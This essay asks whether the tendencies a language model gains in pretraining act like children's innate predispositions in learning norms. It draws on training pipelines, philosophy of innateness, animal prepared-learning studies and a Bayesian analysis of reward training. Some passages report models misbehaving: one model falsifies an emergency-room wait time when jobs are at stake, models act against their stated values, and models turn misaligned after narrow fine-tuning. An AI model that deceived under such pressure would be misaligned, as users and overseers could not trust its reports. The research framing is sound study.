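# Do Pretraining Priors Work Like Innate Predispositions in Value Learning?

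## The question and how language models are trained

Children learn their community's norms, the shared rules about what people must, may and may not do, quickly and with fairly little instruction. Many psychologists attribute this to innate predispositions, which are biases a child has before this learning starts. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, have no evolutionary past, but they go through a long first stage of training, called pretraining, in which they learn to predict text. Developers then train them to behave well. The tendencies a model has after pretraining and before this later training are its prior. Prominent AI researchers have compared pretraining with evolution, which raises the question of whether a model's prior plays the same role in learning values as innate predispositions do in a child.

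In *The Sources of Normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) showed three-year-olds a made-up game called daxing, in which the player uses a wooden bat to push a block across a board until it drops into a gutter. A puppet named Max then said he would dax too, but tipped the board so that the block slid down by itself. Children often corrected him, some explicitly ("No! It does not go like this!"). They rarely did so when the experimenter had presented tipping as just another thing one can do with the board.

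*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model that has only been pretrained, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and trivia about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, answers in two sentences and stops. The training that makes this difference uses much less data than pretraining. For Olmo 3 7B, another model from that institute, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) counts 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pretraining and 45 billion of all later training in how to respond, which is under one per cent of the total.

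In both cases a little teaching goes a long way, and the natural suspicion is that the learner brought something to the lesson.

### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting with the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) from the previous stage. Few developers publish the details, but two open releases describe the whole sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) covers models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) covers a family of six models, the largest with 375 billion.

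Pretraining starts from random weights. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, by minimizing −log p(next token | preceding tokens) averaged over the text. This is the whole objective, so being right, kind or useful matters only as far as it helps predict the text. The largest K2 model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature, and the K2 Team credits pretraining with most of the model's knowledge and its general command of language.

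Midtraining keeps the same training objective but changes the data. Olmo 3 was midtrained on 100 billion tokens and the largest K2 model on about 1.9 trillion. In both cases, the developers chose documents to develop skills the finished model would need, namely reasoning, code and instruction following. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data to prepare Olmo 3 for later stages, and the K2 Team added records of AI agents carrying out tasks. The result still counts as a base model, meaning one that has had pretraining but no post-training, but it has not learned only from what people happened to write. About 10 trillion tokens of the K2 pretraining text are synthetic, and some of that text already imitates the instruction-following examples used in later training. A helpful tendency in a recent base model may therefore have come from human writing in general or from text that developers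 included with an assistant in mind.

Post-training covers everything after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts the next token, but on example conversations in which an assistant responds well, and it learns the format in which a question is followed by an answer. Preference training uses pairs of whole responses, one better and one worse, so the model gets examples of what to avoid as well as what to produce. Lambert attributes manner and tone to this stage. If someone is panicking about tomorrow's presentation, a model could tell them to stop overthinking it, or it could acknowledge the stress and suggest one quick practice run. Preference training pushes models towards the warmer reply. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and updates strengthen whatever led to success. When a program can check the outcome, the result of that check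 provides the reward.

The order of the training stages after pretraining varies. Olmo 3 goes through fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. For their largest model, the K2 Team trained five specialist models by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one network, and then fine-tuned it on 330 billion tokens. The datasets for these stages are large, but small compared with pretraining datasets. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) gives 2,152,112 fine-tuning examples and 259,922 preference pairs for the assistant version of Olmo 3.

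### Reward models

No program can check whether a reply was tactful. For such cases developers train a reward model, which scores responses by how much people would prefer them. The usual construction, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), takes a pretrained language model, removes the layer that outputs next-token probabilities and puts in its place one that outputs a single number. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the scores r until the formula

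P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

fits their choices as well as it can. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of two points means that A wins about 88 times in 100, whether the scores are 2 and 0 or 10 and 8, since only the gap counts.

During reinforcement learning, the model being trained produces several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens of the high-scoring responses more likely. (Olmo 3 instead uses direct preference optimization, which trains the model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.) The scores only approximate human judgment, so a model that optimizes hard against them can pick up their biases, such as one toward long answers. Because the reward model is also built on pretrained weights, any tendency left by pretraining could enter through both the reward model and the model being trained.

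### How much the later stages add

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in 2023, a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training only teaches it which format to use with people. Vergara-Browne and colleagues made this measurable by asking how long a program must be, counting any training data or weight changes it carries, to bring a given pretrained model up to a given score on a task. For Olmo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, was enough to reach 72.2 per cent on school mathematics problems. Without such help, the pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent. The best scores on instruction following required programs of a little over a megabyte, compared with the terabytes of data used in pretraining.

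Lambert thinks the hypothesis leads to the wrong conclusion. He grants that a few thousand examples can change a model's style a great deal, but points out that harder abilities keep improving with more post-training, and that reinforcement learning takes a growing share of the computing. DeepSeek's R1 model, from early 2025, used about 5 per cent as much computing for reinforcement learning as its base model used for pretraining. For Olmo 3 32B, from the end of that year, the base model took about 47 days to train and post-training took about 9. Post-training still uses far less data than pretraining, but it is becoming less accurate to say that it involves far less training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured mathematics, translation and instruction following, so their figures do not settle how many bits it takes to make a model honest.

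### Knowing a norm, acting on it, keeping to it

Value learning is the process by which a child or a model comes to judge and act by certain standards, not merely know them. In everyday speech, people use "having values" for three different achievements without distinguishing them. The first is knowing a norm, which means being able to tell which acts comply with it and which break it. The second is acting on it. The third and hardest is keeping to it under pressure, when breaking it would bring some benefit.

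Young children can know that something is wrong without acting on that knowledge. In *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions*, 46 children aged three to six watched an adult do something morally wrong. Sixteen protested, and seventeen of the thirty who stayed silent looked uneasy or angry. Rakoczy and colleagues likewise suspected that some of the quiet children in their study had noticed Max's mistake but were too shy to interfere.

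Models also show a gap between the values they state and the values reflected in their decisions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that ten models made nearly identical decisions on 3,000 real-world dilemmas, but the values they endorsed when asked only weakly matched the values in those decisions. The human participants were not very consistent either. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that the gap widens sharply when models act as autonomous agents with conflicting goals or under social pressure.

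*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports the experiment that most cleanly separates all three achievements. It uses 248 short scenarios. In one, Dana works in a hospital's administration office, and the average emergency-room wait was 38 minutes. Reporting a figure below 30 would bring a bonus that covers three jobs, including Dana's. Olmo 3 7B Instruct consistently picks the honest figure when asked in the third person what Dana should do. But when it is put in Dana's place and told to reply with a single letter, it enters 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. When mundane sentences replace the bonus and the threatened jobs, the false figure is no longer the majority choice.

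Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, the model took the action it had judged to be wrong a fifth of the time, more often than in the versions without pressure. Some of this gap between judgment and action may arise because the model reasons at length before judging but not at all before acting. That difference is also present in the versions without pressure, so it cannot alone explain the higher rate under pressure. When Reblitz-Richardson had the model reason about the stakes before acting, its choices moved back towards its own judgment.

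### Who compared pretraining with evolution

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who was at OpenAI in its early years, called pretraining "crappy evolution" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He meant that pretraining is the practical way to reach a starting point with built-in knowledge and intelligence, from which something like reinforcement learning can begin. He was wary of taking the comparison far, and said that "we're building ghosts or spirits" rather than animals. A zebra runs after its mother minutes after birth because evolution has equipped it to, but nobody runs evolution on a neural network, which learns by imitating what people have put on the internet.

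Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. He estimated that human DNA holds three gigabytes of information, far too little to specify every synapse, so the brain has to grow and learn for itself. (The trained weights of the largest K2 model take up 758 gigabytes.) Karpathy largely agreed, but said that pretraining both gives the network facts and builds the circuits that let it pick up new patterns from the text it is given, and that he would happily remove some of the facts.

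Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the same interviewer in February 2026 that pretraining is "somewhere between the process of humans learning and the process of human evolution" (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He was puzzled that models need trillions of tokens when no human being encounters trillions of words. Part of his answer was that people get many of their priors from evolution, while models begin as random weights and are much closer to blank slates. On that picture, pretraining has to do some of what evolution does for people and some of what learning in childhood does.

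In these exchanges both men were talking about knowledge and the ability to learn, and about why models need so much data to acquire them. Neither was talking about values. Even if pretraining gives a model a head start in learning, showing that it also gives the model a head start in learning to be good requires a separate argument.

### The argument in four premises

Such an argument would need four premises:

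1. Children learn norms readily because of biases they bring to the task.
2. Pretraining likewise makes some values cheaper to instil than others.
3. The cheaper values are on balance prosocial: they tend to benefit others or to sustain cooperation.
4. This bias governs what the model does, and it outlasts later training.

The premises do not all depend on one another. If children had no such biases, a prosocial prior in models would be just as real, but it would have no counterpart in children. The last two premises, however, depend on pretraining favouring some values over others, and would not apply if it favoured none.

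*Rethinking Norm Psychology* offers a rival explanation of the child's protest that requires no grasp of norms. It proposes that the child protests because the puppet's move is an unpleasant surprise and threatens a reward the child was expecting, and because children have learned that "No!" and "must" get other people to change course. Experimenters could test this by making the wrong move as familiar as the right one, or by changing which move earns the child a reward. If protests then tracked familiarity or reward instead of the rule, daxing would be poor evidence of an early understanding of norms. That result alone would not refute the premise, since a general readiness to copy others or to care about their approval would also be a bias that children bring. The premise would fail if evidence showed that ordinary learning, with no relevant head start, accounts for how fast children learn.

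The claim that some values are easier to learn should mean that they need fewer examples, less training or fewer bits to reach the same reliability. Pretraining must also make some values easier to learn than others, since a network that learned honesty and deceit equally fast would have no bias between them. Researchers can test this by training copies of one base model towards opposed values, on datasets matched for length, wording and clarity, and comparing how much data or training each copy needs. Finding no difference would count against the claim, and so would finding a difference that disappeared once the datasets were matched.

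Even if some values are easier to instil than others, the easier ones might be the wrong ones, because text is full of flatterers, liars and villains as well as decent people. Evidence that cruelty or deceit is as easy to instil as kindness would count against a prosocial lean. A lean that appeared only in base models whose developers had mixed assistant-style examples into the earlier stages of training would also weaken the case, because it would come from the developers' choices and not from human writing in general.

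A natural way to test whether the bias governs a model's behavior and lasts is to post-train the same pretrained weights in two different ways. Reblitz-Richardson compares one such pair. Under pressure, Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B acts against its own judgment, but the test detected no gap between judgment and action in the Tülu 3 version, which starts from the same weights. This is what one would expect if later training determines what a model does. However, this is a single pair of small models tested on multiple-choice scenarios, and both models could have learned their standard in pretraining even if they differ in how firmly they hold to it. Stronger evidence against the premise would be a bias that a brief, unrelated fine-tuning erased, or one that appeared in what models say about right and wrong but never in what they do.

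## What makes a predisposition innate

Calling a child's bias innate says where it came from as well as what it does. People ordinarily think of an innate trait as part of a creature's inborn nature, which will appear however the creature is raised. The philosopher Richard Samuels cites a study in which adults imagined a cow that had grown up among pigs and assumed it would moo.

This idea is hard to define. Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, examined many proposed definitions, and the obvious ones fail. "Innate" can't just mean present at birth, because babies learn in the womb and much sexual and parental behaviour appears only in adulthood. It can't mean produced by genes alone, because no trait develops that way. It can't mean heritable either, because heritability measures how much of the variation in a population is associated with genetic differences. If the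 only people without two legs had lost one in an accident, having two legs would not count as innate under that definition.

### Primitivism

Under Samuels's own proposal, primitivism, psychology must be unable, even in principle, to explain how the creature acquired an innate trait, and the trait must result from normal development. Learning is a psychological process, so the first condition excludes everything learned. The second excludes cases like brain injury. Damage to part of the frontal lobes can leave an adult with the dispositions of a sociopath, and hardly anyone would call those dispositions innate, even though they weren't learned.

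Primitivism easily handles a standard hard case, the belief that water is wet. Nearly every child comes to hold this belief, but children learn it by splashing about in water, so it is not innate.

Songbirds are a harder case for primitivism. Mameli and Bateson describe some that must learn their song from adults of their own species, and others that produce the right song after hearing any birdsong at all. The second kind need experience, but they can't have copied the song from what they heard. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that this kind of triggering is not a psychological process, which would make the song innate, but many behavioural biologists count it as psychological, which would mean the song isn't innate. Mameli and Bateson object that primitivism makes innateness depend on where psychology ends and biology begins, when they think nothing important depends on where that line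 is drawn.

In birds that learn their song, one trait can be learned while a related one is innate. If something in the bird leads it to copy its own species and ignore others, that selectivity could be innate even though the song is not.

### Canalization

Ariew (1996), in *Innateness and Canalization*, started instead from the stability of certain traits. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had observed that female mallards raised almost entirely among pintail ducks took no sexual interest in pintail drakes, but began mallard courtship the first time they saw a male mallard. Ariew explained such cases by canalization, which the biologist C. H. Waddington defined as "the capacity to produce a particular definite end-result" despite variation in conditions at the start and during development. On Ariew's account, a trait is innate to the degree that its development is canalized. Limbs are highly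 canalized because they grow normally in all but the harshest conditions, whereas speaking French is not, since it takes very specific experience.

Natural selection can canalize a trait that began as a reaction to the environment. Waddington exposed fruit-fly embryos to ether, and some developed a second thorax. He then bred from flies that could respond this way, and after about twenty generations some flies grew the second thorax without ether.

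The belief about water is a harder case here. As Mameli and Bateson point out, the only way to raise a child without it would be to keep the child away from liquid water. They use this example against an account similar to canalization, on which a trait is innate if only environments foreign to the species' evolution could change it, but it seems to count against Ariew's version too. The belief appears in nearly every environment a child could survive in, yet it is learned. A trait may be universal because its development resists disturbance, or simply because every learner encounters the same facts.

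*Innateness as Closed Process Invariance* offers another definition, meant to avoid the problems of primitivism and canalization. An innate trait must develop across the normal range of environments, and it must be produced by a closed process, meaning one that tends towards only one result. Learning is an open process, since a child in a sufficiently strange world would have learned something else about water.

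### One word for several properties

Mameli and Bateson doubt that any single definition of innateness will do. They think the everyday idea combines several properties, such as developing reliably, being hard to change and not being learned, and that researchers have assumed these go together without properly checking. A trait can have some of these properties without the others. The human smile appears reliably in the fifth or sixth week after birth, but social life then changes it a great deal. Many food preferences depend on experience but are hard to change once they have formed.

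Paul Griffiths, a philosopher of biology, also doubts that science has any use for the concept of innateness. Khalidi (2009) identifies canalization as the account that Griffiths and his co-author Edouard Machery most want to undermine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* lists five explanations for why claims of innateness are so controversial in science, one of which is that innateness is a "deeply muddled concept".

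Mameli and Bateson leave open the possibility that the properties associated with innateness usually occur together. Until someone shows that they do, it is safer to name the specific property, such as not being learned, developing reliably or resisting change, and to give evidence for it.

### Prepared learning

One such property, which is easy to measure, is how readily an animal learns to connect two particular events. Psychologists call it prepared learning when an animal's evolutionary history makes some connections much easier to learn than others.

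In John Garcia and Robert Koelling's classic 1966 experiment, rats drank sweet water accompanied by a light and a noise. Some then received an electric shock, and others received X-rays that made them ill. As Garcia (1981) recounted, the shocked rats afterwards avoided the "bright, noisy water" but not the sweet water, while the rats that had been ill did the opposite. What the rats learned to avoid depended on the pairing of cue and consequence. If taste were simply the more noticeable cue, both groups should have avoided the sweet water. Garcia and his colleagues later repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste, and found that rats avoided a size after shock and a taste after illness.

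Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, studied the fear of snakes, which many people share. Human adults are poor subjects for this research because they have all heard things about snakes. The 22 monkeys in the first experiment had grown up in a laboratory and had never seen a snake or a flower. They watched films of another monkey that was terrified of a live snake or a very large toy one. The researchers had edited the films so that the monkey seemed to one group of viewers to be reacting to a smaller toy snake, and to the other group to be reacting to silk flowers, but both groups saw the same display of fear.

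Before the films, monkeys in both groups promptly reached over the toy snake or the flowers to get food. After twelve viewing sessions, those that had seen the snake version hesitated much longer at the toy snake and showed more distress, such as clutching the cage or retreating to the back of it. Those that had seen the flower version reached over the flowers as quickly as before.

A second experiment, with 20 monkeys, used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit, and every film showed both. Monkeys that watched a filmed monkey react fearfully to the crocodile and calmly to the rabbit came to fear the crocodile. Monkeys that saw the reverse came to fear neither. This rules out the explanation that frightening films make monkeys nervous of anything reptilian, since the second group would then have become wary of the crocodile too. In a companion study, Cook and Mineka found that monkeys learned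 about equally fast whether toy snakes or flowers signalled a food reward. So monkeys do not readily learn to fear flowers, even though they can learn to associate them with food.

The evolutionary explanation for the bias is less certain than the bias itself. Cook and Mineka had little direct evidence that snakes had preyed on the ancestors of rhesus monkeys, and even less for crocodiles. They also could not say which features of a rubber toy the monkeys were responding to. They suggested testing primates that evolved without dangerous snakes, which should not show the bias if the explanation is right.

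Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens controlled the evolutionary history of fruit flies themselves in an experiment published in 2014. It first appeared in Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), which outlines the design. The flies chose between two places to lay eggs, which differed in colour and smell, after bitter quinine had marked one of them as the wrong choice. *“Prepared learning” in bats (2016)*, an article by a bat researcher, describes four artificial worlds: one where only colour was a reliable guide to the quinine, one where only smell was, one where both were, and one where neither was. After 40 generations, flies from the world where only smell was reliable learned about smells better than colours, and flies from the world where only colour was reliable learned about colours better than smells. Dunlap told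 UMSL (2014), her university's news site, that explanations of prepared learning had until then been "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking".

Another experiment in the thesis ran for 30 generations and varied how reliable experience was and whether the best action stayed the same. The combination determined whether the flies evolved to learn or to respond without learning. Selection can produce several things, including a bias in learning and a fixed response that needs no learning.

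### What the bias contributes

In each of these experiments, the animal still has to learn from experience. A rat that never falls ill has no reason to avoid sweet water, and the laboratory monkeys were not afraid of toy snakes until they saw another monkey show fear. The bias affects how much evidence the animal needs to learn a given lesson.

How quickly an animal learns can depend heavily on its species and on the cue. The flower-feeding bat *Glossophaga soricina* learns the location of food at once. But when these bats had to learn which of two shapes held food, they took more than 5,000 trials to reach 85 per cent correct, because they could not ignore which side the shape was on. An insect-eating Natterer's bat accidentally slid into a round bowl of mealworms and then kept returning to that bowl, even when it was empty and a square bowl nearby held live worms. That was a single animal,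 but a later study trained four more Natterer's bats to connect shapes with food.

Experience can also override a preference that the animal never learned. Flower bats that have never met a certain sulphur compound will fly straight to a test tube of it, because some of the flowers their species feeds on give it off. But if an experimenter moves a familiar feeder with that smell a few feet, the bats first hover where they had learned to find it, and only then go to the feeder.

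### Applying the definitions to pretrained weights

Pretrained weights are not innate under primitivism, because they are learned. Psychologists disagree about what learning is, and some accounts are narrow, but any account broad enough to cover a neural network includes repeatedly adjusting it to predict trillions of tokens of text. If a network instead had no psychology, none of its traits would have a psychological explanation. The effects of fine-tuning would then be as innate as those of pretraining, but the comparison needs to distinguish the two. If anything in a language model is innate in Samuels's sense, it is the network's design, update rule and random starting weights, which exist before any training and don't much resemble a disposition to be kind.

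If innateness means canalization, an experiment could test which of a model's tendencies are innate. Researchers could pretrain many networks from different random starts and on different selections of text, and see which tendencies appear every time. Those tendencies would be canalized to the extent that the starts and text varied. But developers draw much of their text from the same web, so a tendency common to all their models might be like the belief about water, which every learner acquires from the same evidence. To find out, researchers would have to vary the text much more than developers normally do, for instance by removing whatever they suspect produces the tendency. The stricter requirement of a closed process excludes nearly everything a model learns in pretraining, since a network trained on different text would learn to predict different things.

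Mameli and Bateson's warning also applies to base models. A tendency in a base model is present before fine-tuning and may be common to many models, but neither fact shows that it is hard to remove, so that has to be tested separately.

### Innate relative to a stage

The comparison can still hold in a weaker sense, because innateness can be relative to a particular kind of learning. A surgeon's steady hands, for example, might come from a childhood spent building model aeroplanes rather than from surgical training. Similarly, a bias can count as innate relative to fine-tuning if it exists before fine-tuning starts, was not produced by the fine-tuning data, and changes how much of that data the model needs to learn one thing rather than another. Pretrained weights automatically meet the first two conditions. Whether they meet the third for values is an empirical question, which the prepared-learning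 experiments answered for taste, snakes and smells.

The obvious objection is that these three conditions make any earlier learning innate. A French speaker will need fewer Italian lessons. Their French counts as innate relative to an Italian course because they knew it before the lessons, the lessons did not produce it, and it makes Italian easier to learn than, say, Hungarian. Yet Ariew gives French as an example of a skill that is not highly canalized, and a sense of "innate" that includes it no longer separates inborn traits from taught ones.

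It seems better not to call pretraining innate, and to say only that it may do for fine-tuning what an innate bias does for a child's learning. One could argue that pretraining is special because it is so large and because developers can fine-tune the same weights in many directions, much as members of one species grow up in many cultures. But this makes it different only in degree from other early learning, since a long childhood also comes before many later lessons.

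The concession weakens the analogy with innate predispositions. If a child's bias towards learning norms is innate, the child did not get it from the community whose norms it is learning. A language model may have got its bias from that very source, because the pretraining text is full of people stating norms, arguing about them and scolding those who break them. When a model learns honesty quickly in fine-tuning, it may be ready to learn it, as the monkeys were ready to learn fear of snakes, or it may already have learned much of it in pretraining.

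Cook and Mineka could tell these apart because they tested their monkeys before the films and found no fear. The equivalent for language models is to test the base model before any fine-tuning, both for what it can say about honesty and for how often it behaves honestly. Cook and Mineka's reward experiment also has an equivalent. If a model needed more examples to become deceitful than to become honest, the deceitful examples might just be harder to learn from. To rule this out, researchers would have to check that the model learned just as fast from those examples when the task was neutral, such as labelling which replies were lies.

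A base model trained on trillions of words will almost certainly do well on the first half of such a pretest, since it has learned from the text which acts people count as honest. The comparison with prepared learning is therefore weak for knowing a norm, because fine-tuning has little left to teach. The comparison is more likely to hold for acting on the norm and keeping to it under pressure, because a model that can recite the rule may still have to learn to follow it.

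## What a prior is in a pretrained model

A prior is how probable a learner takes each hypothesis to be before it sees some piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the probability each hypothesis should have afterwards:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis and d is the evidence. P(h) is the prior. P(d | h), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(h | d), the posterior, is the learner's updated view. P(d) is the probability of the evidence over all the hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

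Suppose two children watch an adult push the block with the bat in the daxing game. Before watching, one child gives a probability of 0.5 to this being a rule, and the other gives it 0.05. Suppose each demonstration is four times as likely if there is a rule as if there isn't. After one demonstration, the first child's probability is 0.8 and the second's is 0.17. The second child needs three demonstrations to reach 0.77. Both learn from the same evidence in the same way, but the first child needs about two fewer demonstrations because of the higher prior.

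A prior is always relative to some evidence, just as a bias can be innate relative to fine-tuning.

Researchers can measure some of a model's priors directly. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked GPT-4 how long a man of a given age would live, drew a new age at random between 1 and the answer, and asked again. If a learner follows Bayes' rule, its answers in such a chain end up distributed according to its prior, whatever the starting age. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of twelve rounds for each of several questions. The resulting priors about lifespans, coin flips and causes looked broadly like those of people who did the same tasks. But GPT-4 had already been post-trained, so these priors reflect post-training as well as pretraining, and they concern facts instead of conduct.

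### Three things called a prior

A language model's "prior" can mean any of three things, and it is easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for another.

A "prior" may mean the biases of the network's design and of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts its weights. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) review several of these biases in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. Transformers, the design behind most language models, cannot recognise certain formal languages. Networks also learn simple statistical patterns before complicated ones, so a language model learns the frequencies of single words first, then of pairs, then of triples. These biases come closest to being innate in Samuels's sense.

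"Prior" may instead refer to a model's learned representations, the internal patterns of activity by which it treats some situations as alike and others as different. A model that already distinguishes lies from honest mistakes needs only a few examples to learn which of the two to avoid, because it doesn't have to learn the distinction first.

Or they may mean the default probability of each behaviour, which is how often the model would produce it without further training. Some researchers use the term "alignment prior" in this sense. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows theoretically that some methods, such as sampling many responses and keeping the best, succeed only if the pretrained model already puts enough probability on good responses, and that next-token prediction tends to produce models that do.

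A pretrained model's representations do not determine its default probabilities. A base model trained on many crime novels might distinguish lies from truth perfectly and still lie often when it continues a story. Good representations make a distinction easy to learn, but only the default probabilities favour one side of it.

### Reward training as a Bayesian update

For default probabilities, there is a formula for how the starting point affects the result. It applies to reinforcement learning in which the developer rewards good responses but also penalises the model for moving away from its base. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the ideal outcome of this training has the form of a Bayesian posterior:

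π_r(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β·r(x,y)) / Z_x

The prompt is x and the response is y. π_base(y|x) is the probability that the base model gives that response to that prompt, and π_r(y|x) is the probability after ideal training. The reward r(x,y) is the score of the response. β sets how strongly the reward counts against the pull of the base model, and exp is the exponential function. Z_x is the sum of π_base(y|x)·exp(β·r(x,y)) over all possible responses, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. (Many papers, including that of Korbak and colleagues, write β for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/β here.)

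The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute KL(π‖π_base), take the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_base(y|x) for each response and average it over the responses that the trained model π gives. The result is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. Training tries to maximise

average reward − (1/β) · KL(π‖π_base)

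The derivation is short, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version of it. Multiplying the objective by β changes nothing about which model is best, and turns it into the average, over the model's responses, of

β·r(x,y) − log π(y|x) + log π_base(y|x)

Taking logarithms of the formula for π_r gives β·r(x,y) + log π_base(y|x) = log π_r(y|x) + log Z_x. Substituting this into the objective leaves log Z_x − KL(π‖π_r). Since Z_x does not depend on π, the model being trained, the objective improves only when the divergence from π_r shrinks, and it is highest when π equals π_r.

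π_base corresponds to the prior in Bayes' rule, exp(β·r) to the likelihood, and Z_x to the probability of the evidence. Korbak and colleagues give a case where the match is exact. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a response is inoffensive, and β is 1, then π_r is the base model's distribution over responses, given that the response is inoffensive.

The match is usually looser, because a developer picks β and a score for tact is not evidence about any fact. The reward may also depend on the prior, since *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some reward models' biases to their base models.

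#### A worked example

Suppose a base model answers an upset user kindly with probability 0.20. Kind replies all earn the same reward, other replies all earn the same lower one, and Δr is the gap between them. It is easiest to work with odds, because Z_x cancels:

odds after training = odds before training · exp(β·Δr)

A probability of 0.20 means odds of 0.25. If β·Δr is 2, training multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4. That gives odds of about 1.85, so the model now answers kindly with a probability of about 0.65.

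Now suppose the kind reply starts with a probability of 0.002. The same reward raises it only to about 0.015. Raising it to 0.65 requires a β·Δr of about 6.8.

So the rarer behaviour needs more than three times the reward pressure, although it starts out a hundred times less probable. The β·Δr needed grows with the logarithm of how rare the behaviour is, rising by about 2.3 for every tenfold drop in the starting odds. Under this formula, a low default probability makes a value harder to instil, but any reply with a probability above zero can still be reached. Dymetman calculates that making 90 per cent of responses acceptable takes a β·Δr of 4.4 if the base model manages 10 per cent, 2.2 if it manages half and zero if it already manages 90. Comparing two base models at the same β therefore mostly shows where each one started.

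The formula also implies that the ideal trained model keeps the base model's relative odds between replies that earn equal rewards. If the base model is three times as likely to give one such reply as another, the ideal trained model is too. A reward that only penalizes swearing would therefore leave the relative odds of all replies without swearing unchanged, including cruel ones.

### When the formula stops describing real training

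Some developers drop the penalty. Dymetman cites recent work on reasoning models in which researchers call it needlessly conservative. Without it, the ideal outcome no longer depends on the base model, because all models that always earn the top reward are equally good, even one that repeats a single correct answer. The base model then influences the result only through its effect on where training starts and which path it takes. But leaving out an explicit penalty may make less difference than this suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from its base.

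Other developers keep the penalty but change the reference model. In its experiments, *ARMOR* (2026) measures divergence from the best model found so far instead of from the original base. If each round reached its optimum, the rewards would add up across rounds. Four rounds with a β·Δr of 2 each would raise the probability of the kind reply from 0.002 to about 0.86, so a long series of mild updates can overcome a strong prior.

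Sampling limits reinforcement learning even more, because training can reward only the responses that the model produces. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes correct answers so improbable that a finite number of samples will almost never include one. If a model produces 16 replies to a prompt, the chance that none of them is kind is about 3 per cent when kindness has a probability of 0.20, and about 97 per cent when it has a probability of 0.002. The logarithmic penalty in the formula therefore understates how hard it is to reinforce a rare response in practice. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the developer supplies the kind replies, but it has no reward, so the formula doesn't describe it.

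The network may also be unable to represent the ideal outcome. Dymetman built a tiny example with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and rewarded those that began and ended with the same symbol. The model being trained chose each symbol by looking only at the previous one, so it could not reliably match the last to the first while varying the middle. It put 97 per cent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 with β at 5, and on 000 alone with β at 10. The ideal model would have given about 49 per cent to the six acceptable sequences with a different middle symbol, which the trained model rarely produced. Real language models are far more flexible, but Dymetman thinks the same pressure helps explain why reasoning models lose variety in training. If so, the base model's leanings among equally rewarded replies are less likely to survive training than the formula implies.

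Lastly, the formula treats each prompt separately. It implies that rewarding kind replies to people who are nervous about a presentation would leave replies to bereaved people unchanged. In a real network, the same weights produce both kinds of reply, so a change to one also affects the other to the extent that the network represents the two situations similarly. Default probabilities alone cannot predict how far a change will spread.

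### Measuring what is easier to instil

The formula measures ease by how much reward pressure is needed. An experimenter testing whether honesty is easier to instil than deceit could use at least four other measures, but each can mislead.

The most natural measure of a prior's strength is the number of examples needed to reach a given reliability. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how this measure can mislead. It studied emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly in general after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. At first, a handful of good examples seemed to undo the damage, which looks like a strong tendency to return to good behaviour. But the good and bad examples differed in length, and this explained most of the effect. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could switch the models between bad and good behaviour repeatedly.

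Another measure is the size of the change to the weights, but a small change in weights can change behaviour a lot, and vice versa. Counting the bits needed to describe the change, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did, partly avoids this problem. One can also measure the change in behaviour with KL divergence. In the worked example, Dymetman's formula for the minimum divergence needed gives about 0.48 for going from 0.20 to 0.65 and about 3.4 for going from 0.002 to 0.65, which is about seven times as much.

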